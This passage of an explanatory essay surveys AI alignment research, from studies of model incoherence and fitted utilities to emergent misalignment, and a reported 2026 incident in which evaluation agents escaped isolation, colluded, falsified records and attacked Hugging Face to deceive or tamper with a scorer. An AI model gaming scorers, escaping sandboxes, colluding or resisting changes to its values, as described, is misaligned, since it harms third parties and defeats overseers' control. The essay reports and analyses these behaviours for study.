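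In the second system, incoherence equals the pass rate, as it does whenever all tests are equally likely to fail at random. A system that fails this way only 1% of the time has an incoherence of 0.99. So high incoherence doesn't mean that a system fails often, and a model's incoherence can rise because the model has improved.

### What the researchers tested

Hägele and colleagues used four kinds of task, each with a known right answer, because bias has no meaning without one:

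| Task | What the model does | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| **GPQA and MMLU** | Answers multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge | The correct option |
| **SWE-bench** | Fixes reported faults in real software | The code passes its tests |
| **Safety questions** | Answers questions such as whether it would accept changes to its objectives | The answer that safety researchers want |
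| **Imitating an optimiser** | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Reaching that point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The team did its research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much more capable systems. For most tasks, the researchers collected at least 30 runs per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the split, and two other versions gave similar patterns.

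The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run when asked a multiple-choice question about being disconnected.

More mistakes do not automatically mean more incoherence, though one commenter on the study called the result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. If the second system above failed 60% of its tests at random instead of 40%, its incoherence would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. For incoherence to rise as tasks get harder, the mix of errors has to change.

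Hard questions also take longer, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. To check, the researchers divided the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer runs were much more incoherent. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that length is the cause. A long chain of reasoning from any model may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. But when the researchers told the models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Models may instead reason for longer than usual because they are confused.

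### Larger models

Incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

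The optimiser experiment is the most relevant to the dispute about maximisers. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to five million adjustable numbers, to copy the steps of a program that always moves towards the lowest point of a function. They then let each network run on its own from thousands of starting positions. Larger networks finished closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

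If this pattern holds for far more capable systems, future failures may look more like industrial accidents than a machine carrying out a hostile plan. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They also name a large exception, which is training objectives that don't match what people want, as with the hospital's order to maximise equipment. They worry that with such objectives, more capable models would have less and less variance, and the error in the objective would come to dominate. They believe the objective in their own tasks did match what people wanted, so their results provide little evidence about the failure people worry about most with proxy objectives.

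### Objections to the hot mess study

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, disputes both the paper's definition of incoherence and its conclusions. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it might still pursue goals that harm people. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. The post argues that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense, which suggests an agent too muddled to carry out a plan.

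This criticism is correct, and the arithmetic above supports it. The post is also right that the results on model size don't support a strong claim. In four of the five groups of questions it discusses for Gemma 3, larger models were less incoherent.

It also makes a good objection to the optimiser experiment, which is that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability. Their bias therefore doesn't represent the danger it was supposed to, that of a capable agent pursuing a different goal. A commenter replied that the experiment still gives some evidence that networks learn the right target before they learn to be good optimisers.

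Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that systems that optimise a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so nobody should expect to produce one without considerable effort. The reply on LessWrong is that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Developers do not pick systems at random, a point Goertzel made about minds, and they are putting considerable effort into building agents that can stick to a long task.

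Another commenter noted that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This player would seem very incoherent if judged against any single "right" move, even though it plays flawlessly.

One of the researchers replied in the comments, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The researcher suggested a narrower name, "cross-sample error-consistency", and listed two other properties that the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run all point the same way.

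The team then revised *The Hot Mess of AI*, replacing "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The abstract on the ICLR conference website uses the earlier term. The summary on Anthropic's website now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. But the revised abstract still predicts that AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

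Another commenter gave the best defence of that prediction. Many people who fear maximisers expect an AI to become very good at achieving goals before anyone has given it the right one. Such an AI would usually know the best way to pursue its wrong goal and have no reason to vary it, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models fail in a different way each time, that is some evidence against the theory. But the commenter said the study, read fairly, was "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

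Even this weak inference holds only if the models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. A model that hid a goal until it was safe to act on it would give the desired answers while researchers were watching, and its few remaining errors might well be random. The study was not designed to detect such a model, and the possibility is harder to dismiss for models that can recognise tests.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

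A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 models choose which of two events they preferred. They asked each question several times, and in both orders in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

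They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies around an average $m_x$ with variance $v_x$. To find the chance that the AI prefers $x$ to $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The chance that the AI chooses $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the AI should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The researchers tested the fit by using it to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

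Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for other signs of maximising:

- **Gambles.** The larger the model, the closer the utility it gave to a gamble came to the average utility of the possible results, as the expected utility formula requires.
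- **Means to an end.** Larger models valued an intermediate situation more consistently according to what it was likely to lead to. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.
- **Open questions.** The researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

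Some of the preferences were disturbing. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but they tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues say that these results do not show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

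The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When an AI chooses $x$ over $y$ in 84% of runs and $y$ in the other 16%, Mazeika and colleagues treat the variation as noise around a stable preference, and their utility function can fit the AI's choices perfectly. Hägele and colleagues would count the same variation as variance if one answer were right. Mazeika and colleagues also asked for a single letter, A or B, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence when models reasoned or acted at length. A model could therefore have orderly preferences in a questionnaire and still act incoherently during a long task.

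### From questionnaires to conduct

Later researchers have confirmed the fit but questioned what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. The researchers then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour, and reported a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. This weakens the inference from orderly answers to maximising, because a utility maximiser's preferences have to guide what it does.

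*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a model has just one ranking. Suppose a model picks one of three rankings at random for each answer: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. These average preferences are circular even though each answer came from a consistent ranking, so a single utility function would describe the model badly.

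A model's preferences may also depend on where people use it, which is the subject of *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). If so, a utility function measured with a bare questionnaire might describe the persona that answers the questionnaire better than it describes the same model working as a company's customer service agent.

So these models have something like preferences, and in short answers those preferences are more consistent than critics of the maximiser picture might have expected. This modestly supports Grace's guess that agents tend to become more consistent. It does not show that the models are utility maximisers, because an agent could give consistent answers without ever acting on them.

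### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure that has little to do with either picture. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the Qwen models built for coding.

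Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second result shows that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about an assistant that gave people dangerous code without a good reason.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow training that erodes a model's earlier safety training. This is consistent with the models' good behaviour beforehand. The explanation is incomplete if it implies that any further training would do the same damage, because training on the secure and educational examples did not. A full explanation also has to cover why only some narrow training changes a model's behaviour outside the subject it was trained on.

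The theory of utility maximisers allows a network to learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, but it gives no reason to expect a model that learns to write flawed code to start insulting people. The failure looks more like the one that threatened Loosemore's swarm, in which many separate objections fail together because they share a source. The experiment suggests that a model's reluctance to insult people and its reluctance to write insecure code partly depend on the same thing, though they might have seemed like separate safeguards. People learned this only by training the model and talking to it.

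### What drove the Hugging Face attack

The most serious test so far happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

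The developers had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. An internal research model, which METR calls "highly persistent", accounted for roughly 95% of those involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they set out to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

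The agents attacked another company largely because of that belief, which was false. According to METR, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Others said they wanted solutions to specific tasks, or access that the group could share. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they made great efforts to manipulate records that humans might also read.

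Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. One agent assigned work to many others, which delegated parts of it in turn. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the cooperation, but METR did not look into this.

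METR acknowledges that its evidence is limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took time to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Some of the records were incomplete, and more than 7% contained deliberate falsifications, though the ones METR found were small and easy to spot. The broad motive is well supported, because the attacking agents' messages, written reasoning and actions all point to the scorer. Exactly what individual agents were trying to do is less certain.

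### Whether anyone saw it coming

Cotra (2026) is an experienced researcher in this field, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had wrong about the attack after it had happened and before she joined the investigation. She had not expected the number of agents, how much they communicated, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, or their efforts to falsify records. She had also mistaken their aim, assuming that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers.

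However, OpenAI's technical report records earlier warning signs. Agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, and their activity caused an outage in early July. The company paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness it had found, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The agents were communicating again by the next day. The cycle of experiment and repair that Goertzel recommended was working in a sense, but each repair dealt with a route the agents had used without removing their reason to look for another.

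OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its technical report lists persistence as a valuable quality that can make misalignment worse.

### Which failures the theory predicted

The theory of maximisers did well on some of these failures and had nothing to say about others:

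| Failure | What the theory would lead people to expect |
|---|---|
| Agents tried to manipulate the scorer | This. Omohundro's robot could raise its count of games won without winning any |
| Agents sought access far beyond their task | This, because access helps with nearly any goal |
| Agents risked their own scores to help others | The opposite, if each agent cared only about its own score |
| Models gave different wrong answers on different runs | Usually the opposite, since a maximiser repeats the action it ranks highest |
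| Training on insecure code led to toxic answers | Nothing either way |

A utility function chosen afterwards can fit any behaviour, as Shah showed with his twitching robot, so saying that the agents in the third row maximised the group's success gives the theory little support. The successful predictions in the first two rows are more impressive, because Omohundro could make them while knowing almost nothing about how the agents would work.

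Those successes also don't require the agents to be maximisers. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information became useful for doing so. Turner and Tadepalli's results also suggest that maximising isn't necessary, since they cover many agents that choose outcomes without it. A swarm or a neural network that pursues goals persistently can have the same incentives, so avoiding an explicit utility function did not protect OpenAI.

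It is harder to judge how close the agents came to the worst predictions. Cotra writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. This is an informed impression, based on the agents' scale, cooperation and ambition. But the aim investigators found was to get a passing score on a test, which is far from wanting control of a company or a country.

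### Whether incoherent failure is less dangerous

Sohl-Dickstein gave two reasons to worry less about a "hot mess", an AI agent that behaves incoherently. Such an agent keeps changing course, so it is unlikely to carry out a long hostile plan. Its faults will also be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a single-minded agent might seem cooperative until it turned on people.

The first reason is sound if mistakes build up. Suppose a harmful plan needs 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the plan about once in 200 attempts. But persistence can make up for much of this unreliability. If the agent notices each failed step and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent completes the plan in about 60% of attempts. Sohl-Dickstein noted that an agent might become less consistent and more effective at once. If its abilities grow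 tenfold while the share it applies consistently falls from 80% to 40%, it becomes five times as effective.

Random errors are also easier to correct when people can compare several attempts before acting. If a system gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each run, a majority vote of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting does not help a system that makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance and left bias almost unchanged. They warn that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually cannot undo an action and try again.

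The second reason depends on how often the failures occur. People will soon notice an agent that fails randomly in a tenth of its runs, but thousands of tests would probably not reveal a disaster that happens in one run out of a million.

The attack on Hugging Face shows a further problem with this measure of incoherence. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack over several days, but the measure could rate it as almost entirely incoherent because most agents never took part. METR reports that tens of thousands of agents were running. If there were 20,000, all with the same task, and joining the attack counts as the failure, then the 700 that joined are 3.5% of the total. This gives a squared bias of about 0.001, a variance of about 0.034 and an incoherence of 0.965.

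Incoherence in this sense describes differences between runs. It doesn't show whether an agent that goes wrong will drift off task or spend days pursuing its aim, and the researchers said they had not studied this. The measure also assumes that each run is separate. If the agents had been unable to communicate, a few agents' odd ideas might not have spread. Once they could communicate, hundreds adopted one agent's plan, and averaging over many agents would no longer have cancelled out their mistakes.

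## Choosing which kind of design to develop

A developer choosing a design also has to consider what it costs and what competitors will build instead. A safe design protects nobody if it works so badly that customers choose a competitor's. Researchers were arguing about this before today's leading systems existed, when their immediate decision was which kind of research to pursue.

### Principled or messy AI

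In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who had proposed the quantilizer, described a long-running disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and several MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The MIRI researchers wanted to develop "principled" AI from theories of reasoning such as probability theory. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, which developers find by training or brute-force search. Aligning it means getting it to pursue what people value and nothing that seriously conflicts with that.

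Both sides accepted most of the case against maximisers, including instrumental convergence and the danger of maximising a proxy objective. They also expected highly capable agents to deceive their operators by default and thought that patches rarely fix the underlying problem.

The MIRI researchers expected simple principles to explain much of what looks messy about intelligence. Taylor's example is minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Somebody could have discovered it by noticing their own thoughts while playing a game. If researchers could do the same for intelligence in general, they could build an AI whose reasoning they recognised, and would know why it did what it did. The MIRI side thought it would be strange to feel confident that the AI was aligned without such an account.

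They also worried about problems whose answers people cannot grade. Training works when somebody can grade the answers, and Taylor limited this to answers that take less than about two weeks of labour to grade. People somehow learn rules of reasoning that work beyond that limit, as when astronomers draw conclusions about distant galaxies. A brute-force search might find an AI that passes every small test but then applies its abilities to large problems in ways nobody wanted.

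Christiano thought that nearly every technical problem is either solvable or impossible for a reason people can find, so he wanted to keep proposing solutions until he found a fundamental obstacle. Because safety researchers are a small part of the field and unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else, he looked for ways to turn whatever techniques already work into equally capable aligned systems. He also suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology. Goertzel, who thought it infeasible to prove any practical system safe, was sympathetic to similar ideas.

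Christiano's approach needs people to oversee systems that work much faster than they do. If an AI makes one decision a second and people review one in a million, a review falls due about every twelve days. A small team could easily keep up, even spending 24 hours on each review, and could use AI systems it had already checked to help. But a random sample this small would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic decision, so the AI would have to recognise which decisions to refer to people.

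Taylor found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling. She suggested that theorists might find a sound method of reasoning that needs far too much computing power, and that developers might then train an efficient network to approximate it. She was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's programme. She thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI is much easier than making every kind of AI good, so she also wanted people to pursue other approaches in parallel.

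Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, was more pessimistic than either side. He thought efficient aligned systems were almost certainly possible, so nobody was likely to find a fundamental reason why people can't build them. But he expected them to take more time and money than systems with simple goals, for many untidy reasons. Human values are complicated, and a system that has to respect them is harder to design, maintain and secure.

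How much this matters depends on whether the aligned system falls behind once or falls further behind with each version. An aligned system that stays 10% less capable than its rival may still find plenty of customers. But if the rival doubles in capability every year while the aligned system grows only 1.8 times, the aligned system will have about a third of its rival's capability after ten years. The untidy disadvantages Dai describes could easily compound like this, because every new version has to be aligned again.

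### Four arguments for highly reliable agent designs

MIRI called its principled programme "highly reliable agent designs". It studied, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that people defended it with four different arguments and often did not say which they meant:

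| Argument | What it claims | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidental utility** | The research has some value for safety | It may also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
| **Deconfusion** | Nobody can align AI while so confused about what agents are | Other research also reduces confusion, and a vague theory may be too far from real systems to help |
| **Precise specification** | An exact theory would let people build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
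| **Prediction** | An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any AI will do | The same, and a theory of every AI is harder to find |

Supporters of deconfusion compared building advanced AI today to sending a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. Under the more ambitious argument for precise specification, developers would get one analysable design. Prediction would be the most valuable result, because it would make opaque designs analysable too, and developers would no longer have to choose between the two kinds. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI researchers. Another researcher, John Wentworth, did aim for prediction, and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which gives practical predictions that nobody could calculate from the underlying physics.

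Daniel Dewey, who led work on AI safety for the funder Open Philanthropy, had doubts about the programme. He knew of no case where a complete theoretical description like AIXI had helped anyone fix a real AI system. He expected early advanced AI to be hard to describe in MIRI's terms, and noted that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

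Dewey estimated that MIRI's programme, once mature, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did little else. He lowered this to about 10% to account for the other research they could do. He still wanted somebody to fund the work, partly because so few others would.

Soares replied that small early mistakes can be very hard to undo. He gave the example of a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He also said that MIRI hoped understanding agents better would help with many failures at once, including some that nobody had foreseen, and did not expect each theoretical problem to match one particular failure.

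Dewey's doubt about whether the theory would apply looks justified in 2026, since every leading system is a trained network that nobody can derive from a theory of reasoning. But Soares may still be right that building systems without understanding them is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were the kind of system Dewey expected, and they surprised experienced researchers.

### Grown, not crafted

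Yudkowsky and Soares made a new version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI, rather than crafting it part by part, by running a training process whose results the developers don't understand. They conclude that nobody can trust the resulting AI to stay safe once it is much more powerful.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a published reply, restates the main steps of their case. Developers train an AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Later it becomes far more capable and gains new options, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it for being helpful. Training could not have discouraged this, because the AI wasn't able to do it then. Most of the outcomes such an AI might steer towards would leave no room for humans, so people should expect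 one of those outcomes.

The middle of this argument is sound. The hospital is a small example of it, because tests of an agent that could move only 20 units showed nothing about one that could move 60. The last step is weaker because it relies on counting possible outcomes as though training made none of them much more likely than the others. Goertzel found the same mistake in arguments about minds picked at random.

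The reply accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that following instructions may generalise a long way. For example, models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. Developers also wouldn't need to start with an AI that could be trusted with unlimited power. They could train one that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a person a year, then ask it to build a trustworthy successor for two-year projects, which could build the next, and so on. Ten thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do more than 8,000 years of one researcher's work in a month. But if each discovery depends on the one before, they would make only ten months of progress in that time.

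A commenter objected that the first step of this plan assumes the problem is already solved. Current models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour, and cheating would be much harder to spot in alignment research. The reply's author answered that people only need to align the first system, which would not be much smarter than they are, because each later system would be overseen by a slightly weaker but trustworthy predecessor. This works only if each system is trustworthy enough to oversee the next. Loosemore's self-correcting machine also needed to remain trustworthy through every change, and nobody has shown that either approach would meet this condition.

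According to the reply, the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%. That seems a fair criticism of the book's certainty, but even a 10% chance of losing control of the world would be a very good reason to look for a design that people understand better.

### An AI that only predicts

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, reviews the incidents of 2026 and describes agents that "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". He proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which dates from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the non-profit he founded, explains the name by saying that a scientist tries to understand the world, whereas an agent tries to change it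 to get what it wants.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case for this design. The design's core is a Predictor, a network trained to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given a prior and a fixed set of evidence. The Predictor is much like AIXI without its last step, choosing an action.

Bengio and colleagues blame unwanted goals on training AIs to imitate people and then rewarding their answers for the effects they have, so they change both steps. They label most text as a claim somebody made rather than as a fact. If somebody writes on a web page that an AI must never let itself be switched off, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote that, and training doesn't reward it for adopting that attitude. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people use the Predictor's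 answers, though a future training run can use those events as evidence.

Separate code decides what to do with a prediction. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the answer would raise the odds of specified harms. If the chance of some harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 0.2% when it answers, the answer roughly doubles the odds. If the designers allow an increase of no more than half, the system withholds the answer. Unlike the verifier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this guardrail relies on a trained network's estimate, so the main question is whether training could produce a Predictor that hides danger. The central theorem limits that probability:

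$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

We group all the Predictors that training could start from by their score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

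$R_{\text{shell}}$ is probably small, because the theorem concerns harms that require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, or by a very large amount, and few Predictors would do that by chance. It is less clear that the second factor, $C_{\text{bad}}$, is small. Training can produce systems that would be very rare by chance, such as networks that write grammatical English. Bengio and colleagues can answer that training rewards good English directly, whereas nothing in their process rewards coordinated deception. But the theorem assumes a limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and they argue only informally that it is small in practice.

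The guarantee also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Even a perfectly honest Predictor would miss a hazard that the evidence doesn't reveal. The step that labels claims and facts is so far a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

LawZero is still working on the model. It started in 2025 with $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada has since promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, as TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports. TRT World also reports that Bengio told The Guardian a guardrail AI has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, its makers would have to keep up with the leading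 companies for as long as those companies keep improving their agents.

Critics of Scientist AI focus on its limited capability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, predicts that it will be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so decision makers will have strong incentives to use something else. Dung and Mai also suggest that agency may emerge almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems, and that even without agency, a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people or help those who misuse it. They still consider the approach promising, and think a publicly funded project could pursue it more easily than a private company could.

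### Combining methods that fail separately

Developers can also combine several methods, but like the constraints in Loosemore's swarm, the methods help much less if they share a weakness. In Dung and Mai's example, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is higher than the risk from a single method that fails 1% of the time.

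Real methods probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one cause defeats all ten methods. The risk that they all fail is then about 1%, and an eleventh method with the same weakness would barely change it. A method that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would halve it. So a mediocre method can reduce the risk more than a good one if it fails in different circumstances.

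To find out which methods overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the method costs.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, as in the insecure code experiment.
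- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | People score answers, and training favours high scores | 5 |
| **AI feedback** | An AI scores answers using written principles | 6 |
| **Weak-to-strong training** | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
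| **Debate** | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| **Representation engineering** | Developers change internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| **Iterated amplification** | A person splits up tasks for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |
| **Scientist AI** | A Predictor answers questions without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

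The first three methods are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. A company that used all three might believe it had three layers of protection when a single cause could defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, since the only condition that clearly threatens both is good behaviour failing to carry over. They could still fail together if collusion defeated debate while early deception defeated representation engineering. Those two conditions may coincide, because models that deceive their developers may also be willing to collude.

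The counts are rough. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table marks iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, although they write that it may be prone to both. A short list of failure modes may also reflect a lack of testing, as with the cipher of Schneier's client. Human feedback has a long list partly because developers have used it on many models and seen it fail. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained by iterated amplification, and nobody has yet had the chance to attack a full-scale Scientist AI.

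### Five questions for comparing two designs

Someone comparing an analysable design with an opaque one can ask these questions in order, because the early answers affect how much the later ones matter:

1. **What is the realistic alternative?** The choice may include a repaired design, a more limited one, or no new system at all.
2. **How much power will the system get?** Count everything it can reach, including through people and other software. If developers would give a trusted design more power, compare the designs with the power each would really have.
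3. **Can people reverse a failure?** If they can notice it and undo it cheaply, they can learn from experience. If not, they need good evidence beforehand.
4. **How hard has anyone looked for flaws?** Ask how likely the search was to find a flaw that existed, and whether the searchers were independent of the designers.
5. **What does the analysable option cost in capability?** Compare that cost with the harm it would prevent. If it is so high that people will switch to something more dangerous, include that harm too.

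Suppose a library wants software to recommend books. It can use a short list of rules that staff can read, or a neural network that nobody can analyse. Both can only display suggestions, and a librarian can remove a bad one in seconds. In a trial with 1,000 readers, the network finds a book they like for 600 and the rules do so for 450, but the network makes five seriously unsuitable suggestions and the rules make one. The network therefore helps 150 more readers but makes four more bad suggestions, so the library should choose it unless one bad suggestion outweighs about 37 good ones. The library hardly needs to ask the fourth question, because readers will soon find most of the remaining flaws and none of them will do much damage.

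The agent that manages a large computer network is a much harder case. The firm could realistically use the planner that would seize machines and resist shutdown, the mass of small parts in which analysts found nothing, or a quantilizer based on its own administrators' plans, or it could keep the administrators. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 90% with the planner, 20% with the mass of small parts, 2% with the quantilizer and zero with the administrators, and that a takeover would cost $1 billion. The firm could also require a person to approve any change to the agent's access, and keep backups that the agent can't reach. These restrictions would limit the damage to $200 million but make the agent less useful.

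| Option | Saving minus expected loss, unrestricted | Saving minus expected loss, restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | $25m − $900m = −$875m | $20m − $180m = −$160m |
| **Mass of small parts** | $25m − $200m = −$175m | $20m − $40m = −$20m |
| **Quantilizer** | $15m − $20m = −$5m | $12m − $4m = $8m |
| **Administrators** | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer is worth using only with restrictions. Without them, the firm should keep its administrators, even though the quantilizer is by far the safest of the three AI designs. If a takeover could spread beyond the firm and nobody could undo it, the $200 million limit would be meaningless, and the firm should keep its administrators whatever the savings.

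If the restrictions hold, more searching could change the answer. Suppose independent reviewers examine the mass of small parts twice, each time with a 50% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there is one, and find nothing. The design's risk falls from 20% to about 6%, its expected loss falls to about $12 million, and it becomes as good a choice as the quantilizer. But an opaque design may be very hard to search that thoroughly, and the firm would need evidence that the reviewers really could find half of such flaws, such as the share of planted flaws they caught in similar systems.
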